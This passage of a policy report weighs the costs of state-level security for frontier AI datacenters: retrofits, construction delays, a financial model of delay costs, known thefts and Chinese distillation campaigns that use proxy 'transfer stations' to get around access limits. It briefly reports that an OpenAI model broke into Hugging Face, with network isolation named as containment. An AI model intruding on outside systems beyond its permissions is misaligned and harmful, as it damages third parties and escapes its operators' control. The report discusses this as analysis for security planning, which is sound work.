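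Edouard Harris put this more starkly in an interview with TIME magazine, warning of dozens of sites that would be "essentially stranded assets" (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). That seems too strong. A campus that can't safely hold a developer's best model can still serve customers with older ones, and the brothers write in their own study that demand for running models would keep the infrastructure useful even if AI never improved again. The developer couldn't use the site for its most sensitive work, which is a serious loss but much smaller than losing the whole investment.

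The study also leaves more room for retrofitting than its summary suggests. Harris and Harris ask the government to fund quick trial retrofits alongside new buildings, and expect some of them to fail. The trials could start with a single chip or a group of eight before moving to a whole hall. They also describe a sabotage attack, costing $20,000 to $30,000, that could close a $2 billion site for six months or more, and report that simple, cheap additions would block the lowest-cost versions of it. So some physical protection can be added later. Retrofitting is in doubt for the shell, the shielding and the chips, where "probably can't" is an expert judgment that trial retrofits could confirm or overturn.

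Developers replace chips more often than buildings. A campus with suitable walls and ordinary chips can become much more secure when its chips are next replaced, but one with excellent chips in an unsuitable building may have to move. A developer that can fund only some of the early work on the doubtful items therefore has reason to spend on the building first, while pressing chip makers for better designs.

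### How long the work takes and how late the campus opens

Only one of these works gives a figure for how long state-level security takes to install. An AI security expert who often works with frontier developers told Harris and Harris that SL4 measures would need at least 1.5 to 2 years under the conditions of early 2025, along with "massive investment". The expert thought moving from SL4 to SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings, and several other specialists agreed. The time estimate is one unnamed person's informed guess.

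Thiergart's 2025 talk contains a similar figure of one to two years for SL5, but as a deadline. Thiergart thought human-level AI might be less than two years away and that the work had to fit into that time. Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were then finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and that the whole effort was about three years late. The task force's figure of six months for switching on SL5 is also a goal.

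The 1.5 to 2 years is also an estimate of how long the security work takes, which can be very different from how much it delays the campus's opening. Suppose a campus takes 22 months to build and its security work takes 24. If both start on the same day, the campus opens two months late. If the security work starts when the building is half finished, the owner has to choose between opening 13 months late and running unprotected for 13 months. The same work can therefore delay the opening by two months or by more than a year, depending on when it starts. This is a more direct reason to design protection in from the start than any claim that retrofitting is impossible.

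Two items don't fit this reassuring picture. First, suitable chips may not exist when the building is ready, and waiting for the next generation of hardware would take longer than any construction schedule allows. Second, there is the obstacle to training one model across several campuses. Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative workaround in which the sites exchange encrypted disks once a day. If that fails, a developer has to find all the power for a training run in one place, and waiting for a bigger grid connection could delay it far more than building the walls would.

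### What researchers would face every day

Most of the slowdown comes from waiting and from restrictions on what researchers can do. Under strict rules, researchers need approval before trying an unfamiliar tool or running certain experiments. A false alarm can lock a workspace until someone clears the alarm. Some experiments become impossible because exporting their results would move too much data out of the enclave. Researchers in different compartments can't help each other with problems or share results.

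Training, running and adjusting models require direct access to the weights, as does interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. The rules therefore slow safety research as well as capabilities research. This weakens one argument for protecting a lead, because a developer that holds off rivals to gain time for safety work loses some of that time if its own safety researchers become slower.

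To save capacity on the narrow outgoing link, Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, so that only the answer leaves the enclave. They also suggest having the best model write only the plan for an experiment and letting weaker models outside carry it out. Both measures keep the weights inside, but researchers outside the enclave would get less from the model than they do today. Faults could also last longer. Under RAND's SL5 list, security comes before keeping systems running, and engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical failure.

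Vetting adds a delay for each new employee. Thiergart called US government clearances too slow for the AI industry, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that a standard government background check can take months or even years. These delays affect fast-growing companies most. If a developer's staff grows by 50% a year and each check takes six months, about 18% of its staff are waiting for clearance at any time, even if nobody leaves. The SL5 draft reduces the effect of these delays by allowing provisional access with extra safeguards.

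Citizenship rules could do more lasting damage than slow checks. Thiergart said that an extremely high share of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and that some of them may be irreplaceable. Traditional government programs would exclude many of them, and a developer that lost a third of its best researchers would feel the effects for years. Harris and Harris, who are among those most worried about foreign spies, still want a way to vet and hire top foreign researchers, for example by expanding a program that US national laboratories already use.

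Thiergart thought it would be extremely hard to persuade leading engineers to move to a desert campus, and Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that they would join a startup instead. The SL5 draft suggests that researchers could work in protected rooms in a city such as San Francisco, connected to the campus by encrypted links. However, it leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against a leading state. If that proves impossible, some of the staff may have to move.

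How much SL5 rules would slow development depends on how many people they cover. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, told AI Frontiers that the rules would bind only small groups, because most work at a developer doesn't require direct access to the full model's weights. The task force's later draft points to a larger number. It requires every computer and workstation on the protected research network to be inside the hardened rooms, which only people with the highest of the five clearances may enter without an escort. A developer that did its main research on that network would have to clear most of its researchers to the top level or have colleagues escort them all day.

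The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they differ in scope. Nevo was talking only about protecting weights, which would leave most staff under ordinary rules. The draft would also protect methods, which most of a developer's researchers know.

### Do working rules cost more than construction?

People who know the industry often expect the rules to cost more than the building. An invented example helps to test this. Suppose an experiment normally takes four days from idea to result, and security adds a wait for approval. If a fraction f of all experiments needs approval and the wait is w times the normal length of an experiment, the number of experiments completed falls by

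f × w / (1 + f × w).

If progress is proportional to the number of experiments, the developer loses the following amount of progress in each year:

| Wait for approval | One experiment in five needs it | Every experiment needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 0.3 months | 1.3 months |
| One day | 0.6 months | 2.4 months |
| Four days | 2.0 months | 6.0 months |

If every experiment waits a day for approval, after 15 months the rules will have delayed research more than opening the campus three months late would have. If only one experiment in five needs approval, that takes more than five years, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the chips and rewritten the rules. The example overstates the loss for researchers who can work on other experiments while they wait, but it omits the work lost when people resign or don't propose experiments because the paperwork isn't worth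 it.

The claim is plausible for a research campus whose owner wants to protect its methods as well as its weights. It is doubtful for an owner that protects only weights and keeps most staff outside the enclave. It is probably wrong for a site that only runs finished models, where the software rarely changes and most of the cost is in the building and equipment.

Automation could increase the share of the slowdown that comes from the rules. If AI models cut the time for an experiment from four days to one, the same one-day wait per experiment would halve the developer's output instead of reducing it by a fifth. The SL5 draft accounts for this by letting AI models write and run experiments outside the enclave, in confined environments, without a full human review of the code. The pace of research may depend more on whether such environments can be both safe and fast enough than on how heavily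 the buildings are fortified.

Better tools could also reduce how much security slows development. Harris and Harris write that falling behind China is equally bad whether through theft or because security rules hold American researchers back. They want the government to support software that makes very secure work more convenient. They think developers could have usable prototypes within 12 months, but give no public details to support that estimate.

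None of these specialists reports a measured slowdown at a secured site. Aschenbrenner's 10% was hypothetical, and Thiergart called the productivity loss from strict compartments "prohibitive" without giving a number. Los Alamos, the obvious historical case, doesn't provide a measurement either. The laboratory opened in 1943 under severe restrictions, with residents cut off from the outside world and forbidden to discuss their work with anyone but close colleagues, and its scientists tested a bomb in July 1945. Tight security is evidently compatible with very fast research. But there was no similar laboratory without the restrictions to compare it with, and physicists in 1943, unlike AI researchers today, couldn't leave for a well-funded competitor.

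A developer could get a better estimate of the slowdown fairly cheaply by putting one research team under the proposed rules for three months, leaving a similar team under the existing ones, and counting the experiments each completes. The trial would miss slow effects such as resignations, but it would need no new construction and would replace the least certain figure in the calculation.

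## Construction records and financial models: what a late campus costs

The cost of opening a data center late is easier to estimate than how much security rules slow research, which nobody has measured. Cloud companies publish their rental prices for AI chips, and satellites photograph construction sites every few days. Phillips-Robins and colleagues used this kind of evidence to build a financial model that estimates how much a delay costs the owner.

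### The Carnegie model

The example is a 100-megawatt data center that a large technology company builds from scratch. The model includes what the owner pays for chips, buildings, electrical equipment, cooling and on-site generators, along with running costs, taxes, revenue and the time until the site starts operating. The owner installs Nvidia's GB200 chips, replaces them every four years and keeps them busy 70% of the time. Each chip earns $10 an hour when new and less as newer chips appear.

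The site's life-cycle value is 12 years of cash flow plus an estimate of its worth afterwards, set at eight times its average yearly earnings. Later payments count for less, at a discount rate of 6% a year after inflation. The American version of the site is worth roughly $10 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it would lose the following amounts:

| Change | Loss of life-cycle value |
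|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Eighteen-month delay | $877 million |
| Doubled electricity price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

A one-year delay loses an estimated $550 million or about 5.5% of the total. Doubling the electricity price does less damage because electricity takes up less than 5% of revenue in the baseline. An owner should therefore be willing to pay at least twice the usual price for power if that gets the site running a year sooner.

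At full capacity the site takes in nearly $200 million a month, so a three-month delay postpones almost $600 million of revenue. The delay costs only $178 million because the late site still operates for its full 12 years and its owner also pays for the chips later. Moving every payment back by a year at a 6% discount rate lowers the total present value by 5.7%, which is very close to the model's result. The cost of delay therefore depends heavily on the discount rate. By the same calculation, an owner whose investors demand a 12% return would lose 10.7% from a one-year delay.

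Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and trust the trends more than any single figure. Their model discounts by whole years, so an extra month of delay can push a chip purchase into the following year and appear to raise the site's value. That is why a one-year delay doesn't cost exactly twice as much as a six-month one. Revenue is a larger uncertainty. In the model, 5% more revenue raises the site's value by 8.5%, so an error of just over 3% in the revenue forecast changes that value as much as a year's delay does.

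The model probably understates what a frontier developer loses from a delay. It values computing power at the market rent even when the owner uses it for research, so it leaves out any benefit from having a better AI model sooner. It also assumes that chip purchases are postponed until the building is ready. Chips that arrive on the original date would lose value in storage. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the cost of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, at $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts, or about $3.8 billion per 100 megawatts. Computing equipment accounts for roughly 80% of that. Three months is a sixteenth of a four-year life, so idle chips would add about $190 million per 100 megawatts and double the cost of a three-month delay.

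Owners can avoid much of that extra loss if they know about the delay early enough. Amazon typically buys servers only a few months before a data center opens, according to *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026). A security requirement raised in the last weeks of construction is therefore much more expensive than one included in the original plans.

### Scaling up to a gigawatt

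Multiplying the Carnegie results by ten gives a rough estimate for a one-gigawatt campus. A three-month delay would cost about $1.8 billion, or $20 million a day, and a one-year delay would cost about $5.4 billion.

This assumes the whole campus opens late, but large campuses open one building at a time. Abilene has eight buildings of about 103 megawatts each, so the Carnegie example is roughly the size of one building. A three-month delay costs the owner around $180 million if protection delays only the building that will hold the weights, and about $1.5 billion if it delays all eight.

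A builder can often avoid a delay by spending more. At Abilene's cost per megawatt, a one-gigawatt campus costs about $38 billion, of which some $7.6 billion pays for everything except computing equipment. A three-month delay costs $1.8 billion, so the owner could spend almost a quarter more on buildings, power and cooling and still save money, provided the extra spending prevented the delay. It might pay for night shifts, for shielded doors ordered before the design is final, or for a separate protected hall that doesn't delay the others.

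An owner who refuses to spend an extra $500 million on protected construction, and then loses three months retrofitting the campus before it opens, will lose more money than it saved. But nobody has published a price for building a campus to SL5, so it isn't clear that $500 million would be enough. Money also can't speed up everything, such as the wait for better chips.

### How quickly companies build

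Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large project takes 22 months to reach first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They count from when the owner announces the project or begins construction, so the figures exclude most of the earlier search for land and permits. They allow another year after first operation to bring the whole site into use.

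The American figure is an average of two ways of powering a site. A site that waits for a grid connection takes about 30 months, while one that starts on its own gas turbines or engines takes about 18. The American projects in Epoch AI's records were faster, averaging 25 and 13 months respectively. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised both numbers because grid queues have grown and because Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects to track.

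Abilene is one of the fast campuses. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say OpenAI energized its first phase in 13 months. That fits Epoch AI's dates, which have land clearing starting at the end of May 2024 and the first chips arriving in June 2025. However, the first building wasn't fully running until around September 2025, 16 months after clearing began, and the last two buildings probably opened in November 2026, after 29 months.

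SpaceX has moved even faster in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that workers began clearing land in February 2025 and that the first 239 megawatts of computing equipment were running by October, less than eight months later. By June 2026 the site had reached 946 megawatts. It had a head start because it already had a building, and the company put its gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. The earlier Colossus 1 took 122 days to build, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site.

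### What sets the opening date

Security work delays the opening only if it finishes last, and a lot of evidence suggests that power usually finishes last. IFP, a US think tank, calls new round-the-clock power generation the greatest bottleneck for multi-gigawatt sites. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* describes roughly 600 gigawatts of proposed American projects whose developers are still looking for power, compared with 183 gigawatts with signed utility agreements. Bryant reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that developers will have about a third less electricity than they need through 2028, with more chips in production than places to put them.

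Those shortages may leave plenty of time for security work, but how much depends on the route to power. If SL4 measures take the 1.5 to 2 years that Harris and Harris's expert estimated, and the work starts on the same day as the construction clock, it compares with actual and typical build times as follows:

| Site | Months to first operation | Security takes 18 months | Security takes 24 months |
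|---|---|---|---|
| Typical US site waiting for the grid | 30 | 12 months to spare | 6 months to spare |
| Typical US site with its own power | 18 | Ready on the same day | 6 months late |
| Abilene, first chips | 13 | 5 months late | 11 months late |
| Colossus 2, first chips | 8 | 10 months late | 16 months late |

The claim that security work can be finished while a campus waits for power is reasonable for an ordinary site on the grid, but wrong for the fastest builds unless the developer starts that work well before breaking ground. Frontier developers have the strongest reasons to choose the faster route of on-site power. However, on-site power becomes harder to rely on at several gigawatts, so the largest future campuses may have to wait for the grid anyway.

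The security work a developer can do during a delay also depends on when the delay comes. A developer that spends a year looking for power before it has a site can vet staff, design the protected rooms and order equipment, but it can't put up shielded walls. If the building is finished but has no electricity, the developer can do the interior work too.

Lack of power doesn't seem to have held up the final months of construction at Abilene. By late July 2026 the last four buildings had roofs and the substation looked complete, but Epoch AI found that crews were still fitting out the interiors. Epoch AI's study of construction speeds allows about 150 days between a finished roof and first operation for interior work, racks and networking. Security work such as sealing cable openings, shielding rooms and inspecting equipment would largely fall in the same five months, so at a site like this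 it could directly delay the opening. Slow chip deliveries might also explain the wait. Satellite images can't rule that out because they don't show what is missing inside a building.

Security work would also need some of the same workers as ordinary construction. Bryant writes that top electricians now earn $750,000 a year. Even a security task that isn't on the critical path can delay the opening if it takes electricians away from one that is. Bryant also writes that companies building their first data center account for almost half of the planned American capacity, and these companies are likely to find an intelligence-grade data center difficult to build.

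Rules requiring vetted suppliers could delay a campus's power supply. Semafor, a news site, reports that American builders rely on imported electrical equipment, most of it Chinese, because domestic factories don't make enough. Transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, can take up to five years to arrive, according to The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*. A security rule that excluded Chinese transformers would lengthen the longest wait in the project. A rule that covered only equipment inside the protected rooms would do much less harm.

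Many projects miss their dates even without extra security measures. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed*, reported that the research firm Currence estimated 30–50% of the large-scale capacity due in 2026 would probably be late. Only about 5 of the planned 16 gigawatts were under construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, object to a similar, widely repeated claim and want analysts to check each project's filings instead. The two positions are partly compatible, because delays to projects that exist mainly as announcements can be weak evidence about the sites that frontier developers depend on.

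Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, reports that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late. When power arrives late, a builder gets extra time for security at no extra cost, but it can use that time only if the designs and materials are ready. Early security planning is therefore useful even to a developer that expects to open on schedule.

Some contracts turn a modest delay into a much larger loss. Bryant describes a $44.6 billion deal for the startup Nscale to supply Anthropic with computing power. Nscale gets only limited relief for supply-chain delays, and Anthropic may be able to cancel without liability if Nscale misses its delivery dates. A supplier in that position won't volunteer for security work that could make it late. The customer would have to ask for the work and write the extra time into the contract.

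### From a late campus to months of lead

The break-even rule needs the delay in months of lead, and a campus that opens three months late doesn't necessarily set its developer back by three months. One way to convert the delay is to compare the computing power a developer has with what it planned to have. If a share m of the planned amount is missing and the plan calls for growth by a factor g each year, the developer is behind plan by

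12 × ln(1 / (1 − m)) / ln(g) months.

If a developer plans to triple its computing power every year and has 80% of the planned amount, it is 2.4 months behind schedule.

| Share missing | Plan doubles yearly | Plan triples yearly | Plan doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 months | 0.6 months | 0.5 months |
| 10% | 1.8 months | 1.2 months | 1.1 months |
| 20% | 3.9 months | 2.4 months | 2.3 months |
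| 50% | 12.0 months | 7.6 months | 7.0 months |

Tripling each year is close to the current growth rate for the largest single sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, about a 3.3-fold increase each year. A developer's total computing power across all its sites may grow at a different rate.

In the same dataset, the sites that OpenAI used in late May 2026, alone or with Microsoft, had computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. One Abilene building supplied around 7.5% of that, so losing it would have set OpenAI back a little under a month. The four Abilene buildings then running supplied 30%, and losing all four would have set it back 3.9 months. These estimates are rough because Microsoft uses part of the shared sites and Epoch AI doesn't track every data center.

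The table shows how far behind a developer is before the campus opens. Most of that gap closes when it does. Suppose the campus would have supplied 20% of the developer's computing power and opens three months late. With the campus running, the developer could do the work it missed in about half a month. A year later, with three times as much computing power, it could do the same work in five days.

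That is a fairly optimistic estimate of the lasting damage. If the developer planned to train its next model at that campus and can't train it elsewhere, the model arrives three months late. If it can move the run and postpone less urgent work, it may lose only the half month. The lasting loss could also be larger if the missing model would have sped up the developer's own research. In the starting example of the break-even rule, the longest acceptable delay was 3.0 months, so one late campus could use up between a sixth and all of it.

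A late campus also probably puts a developer fewer months behind in capability than in computing power, because methods keep improving during the delay. If better methods kept halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a 20% shortfall would put the developer about 1.25 months behind in capability instead of 2.4. But researchers need computing power to find better methods, so the real figure is probably between the two.

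### Why the country loses less than the company

A company that opens a campus late can lose customers to other American developers, but the country loses only the delayed computing power, and other companies may have some to spare. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that in May 2026, when Anthropic was badly short of computing power, its rival SpaceX agreed to supply the entire capacity of Colossus 1, more than 300 megawatts, within the month. When OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, Microsoft took it over.

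Spare capacity is limited, however. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects demand to exceed the company's supply in 2026 and 2027, according to *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). A developer that rents from a competitor may take computing power that another American company would have used.

Even if nobody can fill the gap, the shortfall is much smaller as a share of the country's total. Suppose a developer has a sixth of the country's frontier computing power, and a late campus leaves it with 20% less than planned. The developer is 2.4 months behind plan, but the country is only 3.3% short and about 11 days behind. If a government rule delays every developer's campuses in the same way, the country also falls 2.4 months behind.

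A national delay could also send construction abroad. In the Carnegie model, the United States ranks second of the ten countries as a place to build, but a one-year delay drops it to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If builders moved their largest campuses to the Gulf, the rule causing the delay would protect fewer model weights than intended, and the Gulf sites would raise their own security problems.

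Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, China, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, about as much as the largest American site had in August 2024. A three-month delay at one American campus looks small compared with this gap of roughly two years in site size. But site size is only one part of a lead, and a developer with smaller sites can partly compensate with better methods or by linking several sites together.

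The company still has to pay for the whole delay. Suppose protection reduces the probability of theft from 0.6 to 0.2 and delays a one-gigawatt campus by three months. The delay would cost the company $1.8 billion, which is worthwhile to it only if a theft would cost it at least $4.5 billion. That calculation leaves out the country's losses from a theft, and IFP calls the resulting underinvestment in security a market failure.

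A developer that delays its own campus to protect a model's weights can lose the whole benefit of the delay if it meanwhile rents a rival's ordinary data center to run the same model.

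## Recorded thefts, distillation and the measured gap between US and Chinese models

Renting computing power is a proven security weakness. In the closest publicly known case to a theft of model weights, the intruders got in partly through a cloud company that hosted the victim's machines.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Nobody appears to have confirmed the theft of a finished frontier model since then, but criminals accessed some unfinished weights in October 2026.

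### Thefts and breaches on record

Intruders broke into Fireworks AI, which runs and adapts AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language account, describes two stages. On October 6 the intruders used stolen company credentials to reach digital keys that a few customers had stored. On October 23 and 24 they broke in through an outside cloud provider and ran unauthorized jobs on Fireworks's development machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company later confirmed the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts.

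Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. The group seems to have wanted access to AI models, which such criminals resell through underground services while the victim pays the bill. The weights were probably incidental, and none of these accounts mentions anyone running them.

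A hardened building would not have helped Fireworks. Network isolation might have, because stolen credentials are of little use against systems that can't be reached from the internet. But customers constantly upload data to Fireworks and download models from it, so complete isolation would hardly suit its business. Afterwards the company replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges and separated its systems more strictly, none of which involved construction.

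The best-documented theft of AI secrets took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. The files described the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large models. Prosecutors said he had meanwhile founded an AI company in China and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

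A jury convicted former Google engineer Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding received a sentence of one year minus a day and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

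He is appealing, and in October the US government imposed sanctions on his company and four investment entities. His lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The case proves that an employee could take valuable secrets, but not that a state stole them or that any rival gained a month of progress from them. Walls and shielding would not have stopped an engineer from copying files he could open at work. Software that flags large transfers to personal accounts might have stopped him, and a developer can install it without delaying a campus's construction.

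Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios takes the incident as a sign that models are getting better at long, complex attacks, particularly when someone has removed their safeguards. Physical security at Hugging Face's buildings was irrelevant to this attack, but isolating the network on which the OpenAI model ran could have contained it. Thiergart and colleagues expect such containment to be one of the benefits of SL5.

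| Case | What the intruder reached | Would a better-protected campus have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Documents on AI supercomputers and chips | No, but monitoring of staff and outgoing files might have |
| Microsoft, before 2026 | Company email | No, because staff use email outside the protected rooms |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Systems of a site that hosts AI models | Only by isolating the network the attacking model ran on |
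| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Keys, billing data, parts of datasets, unfinished weights | Isolating the weights might have, but a stronger building would not |

Most of the measures that would have helped in these cases are quick to install, and none would delay a campus's opening, which is a good argument for improving ordinary security first. These cases are weaker evidence against shielded rooms, because the public record probably isn't a fair sample of all thefts.

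### Why the missing cases prove little

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may not know that a theft has happened. Even victims who notice a break-in can take a long time to establish what was taken. In its first notice, on October 9, Fireworks reported access to keys but no sign that account or model data had leaked. It added the incomplete models to the list a month later, after hiring outside investigators. At Google, 22 months passed between Linwei Ding's first upload and his arrest. If someone copied a frontier model in February 2026 and the case took as long to emerge, the public would learn of it around the end of 2027.

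Criminals often reveal a theft by selling what they took, but an intelligence service has strong reasons to keep it secret. A developer that discovers a state theft may also keep quiet, perhaps at its own government's request. The most skilled attacks are also the hardest to notice. Someone who picks up stray radio signals from outside a building may leave no record, unlike someone who logs in from an unusual place. Walls and shielding protect against these harder-to-detect methods, so the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that nobody uses them.

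The lack of a publicly known case is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model, if most such thefts stay secret. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has already stolen one, and a 20% chance that the public would have learned of such a theft. Having heard of no case, the observer should lower the 30% estimate only to about 26%. If the chance of the public learning of a theft were 80%, the estimate should fall to about 8%.

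Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese AI companies don't have the weights of the leading American models. A company with the weights could query the model privately as often as its chips allowed, but Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to query American models through middlemen. An intelligence service might still hold stolen weights without sharing them.

### The distillation campaigns

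On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI described this practice in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

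American developers restrict access from China, but the agencies describe a gray market of proxies, called transfer stations, that bypasses these restrictions and hides who is sending requests. The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among teams, and automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one. According to the advisory, Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Opus by mid-2026.

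The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development work and say it significantly shortens the time and lowers the cost of training a frontier model. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. But their summary gives no figure for the months or dollars saved, so it can't be used to set L or k.

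Some of the dates in the advisory also conflict. The agencies say that by mid-2025 DeepSeek had distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the original R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have the dates wrong. This doesn't undermine the general accusation. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* lists separate reports of distillation from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, though all four have a commercial interest in making the complaint.

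China's Foreign and Commerce ministries answered the accusations differently. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed the country's AI progress to its own technological strength and urged the United States to stop making unfounded accusations, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Four of the accused companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI) did not immediately reply to reporters. The Commerce Ministry also called the claims groundless, but defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reported that the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry's complaint of a double standard resembled an accusation Beijing had made in July, which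 AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) covered.

In November, two committees of the US House of Representatives announced findings on American companies that build Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, into their products. *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), which the House Homeland Security Committee also signed, states that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms are helping to supply the training data. The committees examined the use of Chinese models by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. None of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

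The committees drew on the agencies' advisory as well as classified briefings and conversations with frontier developers, so their report is only partly independent confirmation of the advisory. Their word "much" is vague enough to allow wide disagreement about how far behind Chinese companies would be without distillation.

### What distillation copies

Distillation mainly copies skills that show in a model's answers. The skills the agencies list include programming, mathematics, customer service dialogue and the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before answering.

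A company that distills still needs a capable model of its own to train. Frontier models learn from trillions of tokens, and five billion distilled tokens would be 0.03% of a training set of 15 trillion. They have an outsized effect because developers use them late in training, to turn a model that already knows a great deal into one that reasons and works well. Distillation doesn't provide the original weights or architecture, and it reveals only some of the methods behind them. It also misses any ability that the questions don't bring out, and it can't be used on a model that outsiders can't query.

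Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, concluded in September that China could never get ahead by distilling American models. That is plausible for a company that only distills, because imitation mostly brings its model closer to the one it copies. A company that also does good research of its own could still get ahead. The America First Policy Institute suggests that distillation helped DeepSeek, but acknowledges that when DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, most American developers had yet to publicly match OpenAI's advance in reasoning models.

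Distillation is the strongest objection in the evidence to delaying a campus for security. Rivals collect a model's answers through the service that the developer sells, so walls, guards and vetted chips do not prevent it. Five billion tokens of text take up about 20 gigabytes. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte of weights would take eleven and a half days to transfer, but that text would take less than six hours. A developer could open its campus three months late, and rivals could still catch up by buying subscriptions.

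Measures against distillation also take no construction time. The agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A developer that hasn't done these things should probably do them before it delays a building. One drawback of altering answers is that honest customers get worse ones if the developer wrongly suspects them.

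The same campaigns also support the case for security. According to the agencies, six companies used proxies, shared accounts and switching software for up to two years to get an imperfect copy of these models. Stealing the weights would give them a complete copy that no provider could cut off, and they could use it to produce as much training data as their chips allowed. That is a reason to think the probability of attempted theft is high. If American developers manage to block distillation, theft will become even more attractive.

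The measured gap between American and Chinese models already reflects whatever the Chinese models have gained from distillation, so subtracting that effect again would count it twice. Without the distillation campaigns, the gap would presumably be wider and protecting the weights would be worth more.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The best available figure for the average gap between Chinese models and the American frontier since 2023 is seven months. It comes from an Epoch AI analysis by Luke Emberson, published in January 2026, which Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to Congress that April.

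Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, a similar comparison because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the lag at less than a year and shrinking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, puts it at "only several months". It too relies on 2025 work by Emberson, so it adds little independent evidence about the gap in late 2026.

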